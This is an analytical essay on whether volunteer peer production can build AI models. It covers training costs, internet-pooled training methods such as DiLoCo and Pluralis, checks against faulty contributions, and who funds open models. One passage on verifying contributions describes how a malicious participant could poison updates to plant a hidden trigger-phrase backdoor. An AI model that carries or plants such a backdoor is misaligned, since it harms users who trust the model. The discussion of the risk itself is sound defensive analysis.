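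The project paid its users nothing. In its own survey, 58 percent of users said their main reason was the good of humanity, and 17 percent wanted to keep their computers productive. Of nearly 60 similar projects that Benkler found in November 2003, only two paid for each contribution.

SETI@home was capital-intensive. Its 4.5 million PCs would have cost $4.5 billion at an assumed $1,000 each, but the organisers didn't have to raise that money because volunteers had already bought the PCs.

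The work also suited scattered machines because each volunteer's computer could process a batch of signals without waiting for results from another. Benkler noted that connections between home computers were orders of magnitude slower than those inside a supercomputer, and that scientists had to redesign their problems to need less communication. They also had to allow for computers joining and leaving. Folding@home, a similar project that simulates protein folding, had gathered 572,000 processors by late 2003, but only about a fifth were active at any moment.

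Benkler did not expect this kind of sharing in industries such as steelmaking, where people need large, expensive equipment to do anything useful. Communities do build dams and irrigation systems together, but they tend to adopt quotas, paid officers and formal ways of settling disputes, and so come to resemble firms or governments.

Technology can also concentrate ownership of equipment that was once widely held. In the early 1920s, nonprofit local stations flourished on American radio. Transmitters then became more powerful and expensive, and the companies that held the main patents manoeuvred for control. By 1926, in Benkler's account, a few commercial networks were coming to dominate, and most Americans owned only a receiver.

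### Competition for spare capacity

The legal scholar Strahilevitz (2007), in *Wealth Without Markets?*, agreed that spare capacity drives much unpaid production but called it the "Achilles heel" of Benkler's theory. He argued that if idle computers are useful, somebody will offer to buy their time. He imagined a company that pays PC owners $3, $5 or $15 a month and sells the combined computing power to drug companies. He thought a few people would keep donating to SETI@home, but many more would sell.

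Benkler answered that arranging millions of small payments would cost more than the spare capacity was worth. Strahilevitz doubted this, and added that faster connections might soon move storage and processing from people's homes to central servers. Users would then pay for what they used, and spare capacity could be "a relic of the past within the next decade".

He was wrong about PCs, which still have more capacity than most owners use, but his forecast describes AI services well. Providers keep the chips in data centres and charge many customers by the amount of text the model handles. They can also rent out whole sites. The research group Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that belongs to another AI developer, SpaceXAI. Like the owner of a steam engine, these companies can sell any capacity they don't need, so they have little left to give away.

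Strahilevitz also suggested that no real Acme had succeeded because a drug company that sent its calculations to strangers' PCs might reveal its research to a competitor. An AI company would face the same problem, because anyone who received a copy of its weights could keep them. Volunteers who plan to publish their model don't have this problem, which gives them one advantage over companies in using home computers.

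### What a frontier model costs

A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to track the cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 the estimate was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The estimate includes energy and a share of the chips' price, but not staff.

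Tenfold growth in a little over three years means that the cost has about doubled each year. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that it was growing 2.4 times a year, with a likely range of 2.0 to 3.1, so growth may have slowed slightly. They also broke down the cost of developing several well-known models, this time with staff included:

| | Counting shares given to staff | Not counting them |
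|---|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research and development staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

These are older models, but their cost breakdown shows a problem for peer production. Volunteers mainly offer unpaid labour, which is nearly the whole cost of writing a free program but was at most about half the cost of these models. Even if everyone had worked for nothing, somebody would still have had to pay for the hardware.

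The final run is also a small part of the computing that developers pay for. Before it starts, they test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about 10 percent of that went to the final runs of the models it released. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, though all three percentages are uncertain.

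Serving users costs money too. Epoch AI estimated the spending of three companies in 2025:

| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and everything else | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |

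The Chinese companies' figures come from their stock-market filings, but Anthropic's come from press reports and imply a loss of $5.2 billion. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in September 2026, it disclosed an operating loss of more than $8 billion for 2025 (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*). Part of the gap may come from costs that the earlier measure left out, such as equipment depreciation. The $518 billion compute bill in the headline is more than 50 times Epoch AI's estimate of the company's total spending in 2025, so it presumably includes commitments for many future years.

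Anthropic's $4.1 billion for a year of research and training is close to the assumed price of SETI@home's PCs, though the PCs last several years. The total amount of capital therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than having to raise it in one place. Millions of households can spend $1,000 each without consulting anyone, whereas a volunteer project that needs $4 billion has to persuade investors, donors or a government to provide it.

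Raising enough capital is also getting harder. Epoch AI found that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it has more than tripled each year. If both trends continue, the largest sites will account for a growing share of new capacity. Even the richest companies are stretching their finances. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year.

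### A data centre measured in gaming cards

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power, the electricity their computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling. In November the largest was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 was second at about 946 megawatts. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five.

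A powerful graphics card for gaming draws about 450 watts. The number of cards that would use as much power as Colossus 2 is therefore:

946,000,000 watts ÷ 450 watts ≈ 2.1 million cards

For New Carlisle the answer is 2.3 million. About twice that many people joined SETI@home.

Chips that draw the same amount of power don't always do the same amount of computing, though. Engineers often measure AI capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A 450-watt gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 is about a sixth as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic used in training. Epoch AI earlier projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Matching that would take more than eight million of these cards running at once.

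Suppose instead that 4.5 million people joined, as with SETI@home, that each owned such a card, and that a fifth of the cards were running at any time, as with Folding@home. The 900,000 active cards would equal about 150,000 H100s, which is around a tenth of Colossus 2 but more than the roughly 100,000 that the leading data centres had in mid-2024. The real total would be lower because most PC owners have weaker cards or none. But a volunteer project could in principle find enough machines for a large training run, since companies seldom devote a whole data centre to one.

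Electricity would cost card owners more than it cost SETI@home's users. A 450-watt card running all month uses 324 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $55 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the card would otherwise sit idle, its owner has to buy the power to run it, and Acme's $15 a month would not cover the bill.

Memory is a harder problem. The weights of a 70-billion-weight model take up 140 gigabytes, and a typical high-end gaming card holds 24. Training takes far more memory than storing the model, because the software also keeps a record of how to adjust each weight. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 gigabytes for this model. That would fill 47 cards before counting the text being processed, and the cards would have to work together as one machine.

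Volunteers' computers training a large model would have to exchange results constantly, which SETI@home's computers never did. Sending one copy of a 140-gigabyte model takes more than 15 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, but about three seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre. More volunteers would add computing power but would not speed up anyone's connection. Researchers have found ways to train with much less communication, and peer production of large models depends on how far those methods can go.

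### Whether falling costs will be enough

Volunteers may not need to match today's largest data centres if they can wait, because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

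Suppose that the largest run costs $300 million today, that the cost of the largest run goes on doubling each year, and that the eight-month halving continues:

| Years from now | Cost of repeating today's largest run | Cost of the largest run at that time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $300 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $38 million | $1.2 billion |
| 4 | $5 million | $4.8 billion |

Cheaper chips would reduce the middle column further. The Wikimedia Foundation, which spends about $178 million a year, could afford the $5 million run.

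It would also need to pay for experiments. If the final run were 10 to 23 percent of all the computing, as at the three companies, the whole effort would cost roughly $20 million to $50 million. Latecomers may be able to skip much of this because, as Denain and Wu point out, a competitor that learns what worked for the leaders could repeat their results for a fraction of the original cost. Their evidence is mixed. MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

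The eight-month figure may be too optimistic for small groups. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested many of the improvements behind it and found that the largest gains depended on scale. Most came from the move to the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing used. They concluded that small models had progressed much more slowly than people had assumed. If the halving took 16 months, repeating today's run would still cost about $38 million after four years.

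The other objection is that the best models will also keep improving. In the table, the largest run costs 32 times as much as the repeated one after two years and about 1,000 times as much after four. Volunteers would get a model as good as today's best, but by then companies would have a better one. Open models already trail the best closed ones by only months, but companies trained most of those open models.

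How much the delay matters depends on the job. On Wikipedia, an older model could still suggest translations or help patrollers notice vandalism, and it would do so just as well if better models existed elsewhere. The delay matters more in security, where defenders compete with attackers. The maintainers of curl and Linux receive reports from people who use the newest models to find flaws, and attackers can use the same models. A reviewer with a four-year-old model would miss flaws that attackers could find with the newest ones.

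Running a finished model comes much closer to Benkler's condition than training one does. A small enough model fits on a single gaming card, so the card's owner doesn't need anyone else's machine. The card is also a shareable good, since its owner bought it for games and it is idle most of the day. Spreading copies among many owners also makes a system harder to shut down. *Peer Production of Survivable Critical Infrastructures* (Benkler, 2005) illustrates this with music file-sharing networks, which had survived years of attacks, including the threat of armed seizure of a main server, because many users held copies and no single computer was essential. Similarly, nobody can withdraw a model from everyone at once if it is on thousands of private PCs, as Anthropic or OpenAI can with a closed model.

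## Training a model on computers pooled over the internet

One gaming card can run a small model, but training a large one takes thousands of chips that keep exchanging results. In ordinary pretraining, each chip processes a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change. The chips combine their results into a single update, and none of them can begin the next step without it. In a data centre this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Each step changes all the weights, so nobody can finish one part of the model separately, as a programmer can with a Linux driver.

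### How long one exchange takes

Consider a model with 100 billion weights. At two bytes each they take up 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 million megabits. Over a home connection that carries 100 megabits a second, sending them once takes:

1,600,000 megabits ÷ 100 megabits a second = 16,000 seconds ≈ 4.4 hours

A run of 100,000 steps would spend about 50 years on these transfers. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion weights) would take 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second, by the arithmetic in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

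If the machines exchange results only once every 500 steps, the 4.4 hours average out to 32 seconds a step. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024) report in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* that 100 steps of training a model a tenth of this size took 38 minutes, or about 23 seconds a step, on groups of eight data-centre chips. At the same computing speed, a step of the larger model would take about ten times as long, or nearly four minutes, so the exchanges would add only about 14 percent to the training time.

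Exchanging less often does nothing about memory, though, and this model is far too big for one gaming card.

### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, showed that machines could work alone for hundreds of steps with little harm to the model. Their method, developed at Google DeepMind, goes as follows:

1. Several groups of machines start from the same weights, and each group gets its own share of the text.
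2. Each group trains its copy alone for, say, 500 steps, using an ordinary training method (the inner optimiser).
3. Each group calculates the difference between the weights it started with and the weights it has now.
4. The groups average these differences.
5. A second method, the outer optimiser, uses the average to update the shared weights. It has momentum, so it also carries on some way in the direction of earlier rounds.
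6. Every group receives the new shared weights and starts again.

Suppose one weight begins a round at 0.50 and four groups finish with 0.58, 0.56, 0.52 and 0.50. The average change is +0.04, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.54. If earlier rounds had also raised the weight, the outer optimiser would raise it above 0.54.

Douillard and colleagues measured the results by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average penalty per token, so lower is better. These are their results for a model with 150 million weights, with computing and time relative to the first row:

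| Method | Computing | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | 1 | 1 | 16.23 |
| Eight groups, exchanging at every step | 8 | 1 | 15.30 |
| Eight groups with DiLoCo, exchanging every 500 steps | 8 | 1 | 15.02 |
| One group, taking eight times as many steps | 8 | 8 | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did slightly better than constant exchange, but not as well as one group of computers training for eight times as long. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

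The largest model in these experiments had 400 million weights, and later work found that training becomes less efficient as the number of groups grows. Epoch AI calculates from one such study that going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If that trend continued to 10,000 groups, far more than anyone has tried, a pooled run would need about six times as much computation as a data centre to produce the same model.

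### Sending smaller updates

Machines can also send less each time. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the largest changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, did both, with a descendant of DiLoCo called SparseLoCo. It divides the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest in each block. Each takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block:

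- the full block: 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits
- what the machine sends: 64 × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits

The update is therefore 146 times smaller. The machine records what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so if a weight keeps moving slightly in one direction, an update eventually includes its change.

For the model with 100 billion weights, each update would shrink to about 22 gigabits, which takes under four minutes to upload at 100 megabits a second. Each participant also has to download everyone else's updates, so the amount of data each one transfers still grows with the number of participants. Rounding the updates and omitting parts of them also makes them less accurate. Epoch AI considers the damage modest so far but notes that many of these methods are untested at large scale or in combination.

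### Splitting the model across machines

With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, every participant needs enough memory for the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Pluralis Research that avoids this by splitting the model into consecutive stages. A machine with the first stage processes a passage of text and sends its intermediate results to a machine with the second, and so on to the last stage. Corrections then pass back through the stages in reverse order.

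This creates a new transfer problem. In the Pluralis-8B model, a passage of 4,096 tokens produces 5,120 numbers per token at each boundary between stages. At 32 bits each, these numbers total 671 megabits, which take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits a second. Pluralis designed the model so that the numbers always follow a restricted pattern known to both machines. The sender can then transmit a hundredth as many numbers, and the receiver can reconstruct the originals exactly.

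Several machines hold copies of each stage, and these copies drift apart as they train. Every 20 steps, the machines average a different 5 percent of the weights in the background, covering all the weights every 400 steps.

Splitting the model slows training, because the whole chain moves at the pace of its slowest stage. For each unit of computing power, Pluralis-8B processed 63 percent as much text as a comparable model on H100s in a data centre. Its training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed close to that of a reference run on a single cluster. But the reference run stopped less than halfway through, and its model had the same restricted design. The comparison therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much the restricted design reduces quality.

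Another way to save memory is to train a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many parts, called experts. Different machines can then train different experts. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) reports training a model with 2 billion weights this way on 16 separate 48-gigabyte GPUs, with results comparable to centralized training.

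### Runs on data-centre chips

Four of the main pooled pretraining runs compare as follows. The percentages are scores that Lidin and colleagues measured on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25 percent.

| Run | Size and training text | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | 30 approved contributors, with up to 112 H100s at once | 32.7% |
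| Consilience | 40 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved contributors on Nous Research's Psyche network | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 participants, open to anyone with eight B200s | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion weights, 0.5 trillion tokens | 330 contributors' machines, open to anyone with a suitable card, plus the company's own | Training loss close to the reference run's |

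The INTELLECT-1 training run lasted 42 days in the autumn of 2024 and used computers on three continents. Prime Intellect, the company that organised it, thanked firms such as Hugging Face and many pseudonymous contributors for providing the chips. According to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*, people who wanted to contribute had to rent H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, at around $20 an hour, so they were donating money as well as computing power.

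After every 38 minutes of calculation, the machines exchanged data. This typically took under two minutes when they were all in the United States and nearly eight when they were spread around the world, so they spent 96 percent of their time calculating in the first case and 83 percent in the second. The system coped with machines joining and leaving gradually, but when four of twelve groups dropped out at once, the organisers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

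Covenant-72B did not limit participation to an approved list, but each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. On average, about 17 participants contributed to each round, in which they calculated for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues report the 70 seconds for connections with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. But by their own compression figures, one update is about two gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed. The real connections may have been faster.

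The model is much better than earlier models trained on pooled computers. It scored slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text, but lower on several tests of everyday reasoning. *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the newsletter Import AI, judged that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026.

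### A run on smaller machines

Pluralis-8B came closest to a run on home computers. To join the run between May and June 2026, machines needed at least 24 gigabytes of memory on the graphics card, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. Fifty-five percent of the contributors' machines had gaming cards. Training continued as machines joined 669 times and left 607 times over the 40 days.

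However, the median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory and downloaded at 703 megabits a second, which suggests a rented or professional server rather than an ordinary PC. By late June the most common card was the L40S, a data-centre model, and gaming cards had fallen to about 40 percent.

Pluralis also supplied much of the computing power itself. Its machines ran the first and last stages, and these 24 machines provided about 30 percent of the total. It ran another 20 machines in the middle stages, and if those were of the same type, its total share was more than half.

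The run had more volunteers than it could use. Avraham and colleagues counted 612 internet addresses that tried to join, of which 404 never got in, because Pluralis admitted only about 60 contributors at a time. A training run has to fit each new machine into a calculation already under way, and adding copies of a stage increases the risk that the copies will diverge. Wikipedia can absorb extra editors more easily because a new editor can start work on a neglected article immediately.

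### Chess games and trial attempts

Some kinds of training can be divided among volunteers' computers almost as easily as SETI@home's radio signals. Leela Chess Zero is a free chess program that volunteers began training in 2018, following the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. A volunteer's computer downloads the current neural network, has it play games against itself and uploads the games. A central server uses them to improve the network, then sends out a new version. Each game takes up very little data and can be played independently of the others. Most of the computing goes into playing the games. DeepMind used 5,000 chips to generate AlphaZero's games and no more than 64 to train the network on them. In 2019 Leela won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the best-known contest between chess programs.

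Large language models now go through a similar stage, called reinforcement learning, after pretraining. The model makes many attempts at a problem that a computer can mark, and the software adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Participants can generate attempts separately, even with a version of the model that is a few updates old. Each attempt is only text, a page or more long.

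Prime Intellect used this approach for the model described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025). More than 800 machines helped generate attempts, which took four times as much computing as the training itself, according to Epoch AI.

Participants still have to download each new version of the model. INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion weights, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. Downloading them takes about an hour and a half at 100 megabits a second, and they don't fit on one gaming graphics card. Leela's networks are far smaller. Leela's volunteers also started from random weights, whereas INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model the Chinese company Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, in a central facility.

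### Detecting faulty or malicious work

A network that accepts strangers' machines will receive bad results, some by accident and some on purpose. SETI@home could send the same batch to two volunteers and compare the answers. This check is harder to use in training because different chips round numbers slightly differently, so two machines that both did the work correctly may return different results. Running every batch twice would also double the computation.

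Covenant-72B used a program called Gauntlet to test the updates themselves:

1. A validator checks that a participant is active and has the current version of the model.
2. For a sample of participants, it measures the model's penalty on a little text before and after applying the update. A useful update lowers it.
3. It repeats the test on text it assigned to the participant and text it did not. An update that helps more with the unassigned text earns a negative score, because the participant has probably copied someone else's work.
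4. It keeps a running ranking, and only the best-scoring updates count in each round.
5. The participants' software scales the accepted updates to a typical size so that no single one can dominate the average.

Pluralis relied more on controlling which machines could join. A central service checked each machine's hardware, connection and account, and whether it was running an unmodified copy of the software. New machines received the shared weights for 500 steps before their own weights counted, and the system removed any that failed to complete two of three consecutive exchanges. These measures deal well with slow or broken machines. They are probably weaker against a skilled attacker, because the attacker controls the computer running the supposedly unmodified software.

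*INTELLECT-2* lists checks on computation and sampling, and basic sanity checks, for reinforcement learning. The computation check is meant to catch participants who save money by running a smaller model than they promised. Each machine sends a short fingerprint of the model's internal numbers along with the text it generates. A verifier runs the finished text through the promised model and compares fingerprints. This is much faster than generating the text because the model can process all the words at once.

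CrowdGPT publishes checksums for its starting weights, which are about one gigabyte, so participants can confirm that they all have the same file. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file.

These methods take over much of the work that maintainers do for Linux, and averaging the updates resembles the way NASA combined volunteers' crater markings. But an update is harder to check than the marking of a visible crater, because nobody can see what it will do to the model in every situation. An attacker could send updates that improve the model on the sampled text and also train it to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase. Jia Tan's useful patches to xz hid a similar purpose. An engineer could eventually find the harmful code in xz by reading it, but nobody could find a model's hidden misbehavior by reading its 72 billion weights.

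### How far pooled training could grow

By the end of 2025, the largest pooled runs had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI found that the computation used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up in about five and a half years.

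Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone will pool enough computers this decade. It used two earlier networks to judge how many might be available:

| Computing | Operations in one training run |
|---|---|
| Largest pooled runs by the end of 2025 | 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ |
| Folding@home at its peak, for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| An AI data centre worth as much as Bitcoin's equipment, about $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ |

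A network as large as Folding@home's could have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4, but of the two networks compared, only one as large as Bitcoin's could have trained a frontier model in 2025. Folding@home relied on volunteers, and its peak came in early 2020, when many people joined to help coronavirus research, whereas Bitcoin pays the people who run its machines. These two examples suggest that peer production might match an earlier generation of models with volunteers, but would have to pay contributors to catch up with the leaders.

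The runs reported in 2026 don't show that the 20-fold growth has continued. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, within the range that pooled runs had already reached, and Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²². Two runs are too few to establish a new trend. Growth could matter to governments even if it is slower, because many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can find large training runs by watching a few big data centres.

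### Tokens and control

Participants in Covenant-72B earned rewards through Bittensor, a blockchain network with a tradable token called TAO, and Gauntlet's scores helped determine who received them. Lidin and colleagues credit the rewards with bringing in replacements quickly when participants left. The project's reliance on prices means it fails the peer half of Benkler's definition, but it meets the commons half because Covenant AI released the weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them.

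INTELLECT-1's sponsors donated their computing power, and Leela's volunteers are also unpaid. Pluralis showed contributors a score and their rank, much as Wikipedia shows edit counts, but it also has a commercial plan. Because each machine holds only one stage of the model, Avraham and colleagues hope to build networks from which nobody can extract the complete weights, so that the model's value stays with the people who trained it. Such a model would resemble Törbel's pasture more than Linux, because its contributors would share it and could exclude everyone else.

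In all four pretraining runs, the organisers chose the model's design and its training text. The other participants supplied machines, and a B200 does the same work whoever owns it. Pooling can therefore help with the cost of equipment, but it does not use volunteers' knowledge of what they could do well and what needed doing, which is what Benkler valued most in them.

Control of the network can also become a problem. On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. It alleged that the network's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, held the real authority and had cut off Covenant AI's supply of new tokens, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent. Steeves, who co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet, replied that he had no power to suspend those payments, as The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies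 suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reported the next day.

When Wikitravel's editors fell out with its owner, they copied the text and kept writing on their own PCs. Covenant AI could likewise take the finished weights with it, but to train another model it would again need people with B200 GPUs, and it had attracted the last group with TAO tokens.

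## Who builds and pays for open AI models

A government, a donor or their own employer gave most makers of open models time on one large machine, whereas Covenant AI gathered chips from strangers. Volunteers did much of the work on two well-known early models, but salaried researchers and company staff have built nearly all the strong open models since.

### Volunteers on borrowed machines

EleutherAI started in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. They compiled a large text dataset called the Pile and used it to train GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. They released the model in 2022 with its code and data. CoreWeave, a cloud company, supplied the chips. EleutherAI has since become a nonprofit with paid staff.

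BLOOM, from the same year, was a bigger attempt. More than 1,000 volunteers from 66 countries and over 250 organisations took part, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025). They joined working groups on subjects such as data, model design and hardware. The French government subsidised time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer. The finished model had 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3.

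Hugging Face, the company behind the main website for sharing models, coordinated the work on BLOOM. Between 12 and 45 people worked on the model full-time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and its chief scientific officer had the final say. The working groups helped decide what needed doing, so BLOOM came fairly close to the strict version of peer production, with Hugging Face in charge of integration.

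An EleutherAI developer told Linåker and colleagues that committees were an inefficient way to run such research, because a decision that guides dozens of people has to be a compromise. Benkler could welcome duplicated work on a program because a project can choose between finished versions, but BLOOM's organisers had enough computing time for only one full-size model. They had to settle their disagreements before anyone could see which side was right.

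### Institutes, universities and companies

Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle founded by Paul Allen of Microsoft. Its staff decide how to build the OLMo models, and they release the weights, code and training data together. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia committed $152 million to this work. One Ai2 developer explained that outside partners have to agree on their part before starting it, because a later change would disrupt the experiments.

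Marin, a project led from Stanford University, lets outsiders take part earlier. Linåker and colleagues describe it as an "open lab" that publishes its research from the first day. People propose changes on GitHub and others review the code, much as in an ordinary software project. Google supplies the chips. But testing a proposal for Marin can cost far more than testing a software patch. A kernel developer can try a change on her laptop, whereas testing a new way of training a model may take hundreds of chips.

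Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the public model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters.

Companies make the strongest open models. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that the Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release its weights by 4 November. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December.

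| Model | Who decided | Who did the work | Who supplied the computing power | What they released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI's core members | Volunteers | CoreWeave | Weights, code and data |
| BLOOM | Working groups, then Hugging Face | Volunteers and Hugging Face staff | A French public supercomputer | Weights, code and part of the data |
| OLMo | Ai2 | Ai2 staff and academic partners | Ai2 and its funders | Weights, code and data |
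| Marin | A team led from Stanford | That team and outside contributors | Google | Weights, code, data and records of experiments |
| Apertus | Swiss universities | Their researchers and engineers | A Swiss public supercomputer | Weights, code and the means to rebuild the data |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Large 4, Ergo | The company | Its employees | The company | Weights |

### Interviews with the makers of 14 models

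Linåker and colleagues studied how people outside a project contribute to an open model. They selected the 250 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that developers had adapted from a popular base model. Community-run projects were absent from this sample, so the researchers added some they already knew about. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. One researcher sorted each transcript into themes and a second checked the result.

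The interviewees gave both public-spirited and commercial reasons for working openly. Several wanted models that handled languages the big companies had neglected, such as Polish, Thai and many African languages. The National Library of Norway publishes what it can because taxpayers paid for it. A developer at SCB 10X, an arm of a Thai bank, said nobody talks about a model its owner keeps private. Others hoped to attract recruits, share costs or reproduce a closed model so that scientists could study it. The interviewees were partly speaking for their organisations, so their answers are not directly comparable with the surveys of individual programmers.

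The projects had five forms of governance:

| Form | Example | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama | The company |
| One research institute | OLMo | The institute, though its funders have influence |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, with ten German partners | The partners, under a grant agreement that gives each a task |
| Volunteers with a nonprofit | EleutherAI | A core team for the main software, volunteers for their own projects |
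| Volunteers with a company | BLOOM | The company, on the largest questions |

Outsiders could seldom help train the models. At SpeakLeash, a Polish foundation, a small team trains the Bielik models, and one of its developers thought involving 300 people would be very inefficient. But the foundation's community built tools for collecting data and gave more than 60,000 answers to a survey about offensive text. Aya, a project of Cohere's nonprofit arm, drew over 3,000 contributors to its work on 101 languages. Speakers of neglected languages were especially keen because they knew what it was like to be left out.

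Judging a sentence in Polish takes a minute and requires knowledge that the person training the model may lack. Benkler thought volunteers would do this kind of task well. It can also be done separately from the rest of the work, unlike a change to the model's design.

Collaboration was lowest between pretraining and release, and highest after release. Linåker and colleagues borrow Eric Raymond's contrast between a cathedral, which a few experts build in private, and a bazaar, which anyone can join. They say a project usually starts as a cathedral and becomes a bazaar once people can download the model.

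The study is better evidence of where people can contribute than of how much they do. All the interviewees came from projects that were successful enough to be known, and they described their own work. One of the four researchers also worked for Hugging Face, which was involved in several of the projects.

### The gap to closed models

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days each major open-weight model lagged behind closed models. He counted from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time.

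| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. It scored 337, compared with 323 for Ergo and 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model.

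Other measurements give similar or larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several. The average gap was about three months in October 2025 and four months between January and May 2026, but six or seven months in hacking skills and about seven in a test of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the gap in everyday use could be wider than the public tests show. None of these measurements can include models that companies have built but not released.

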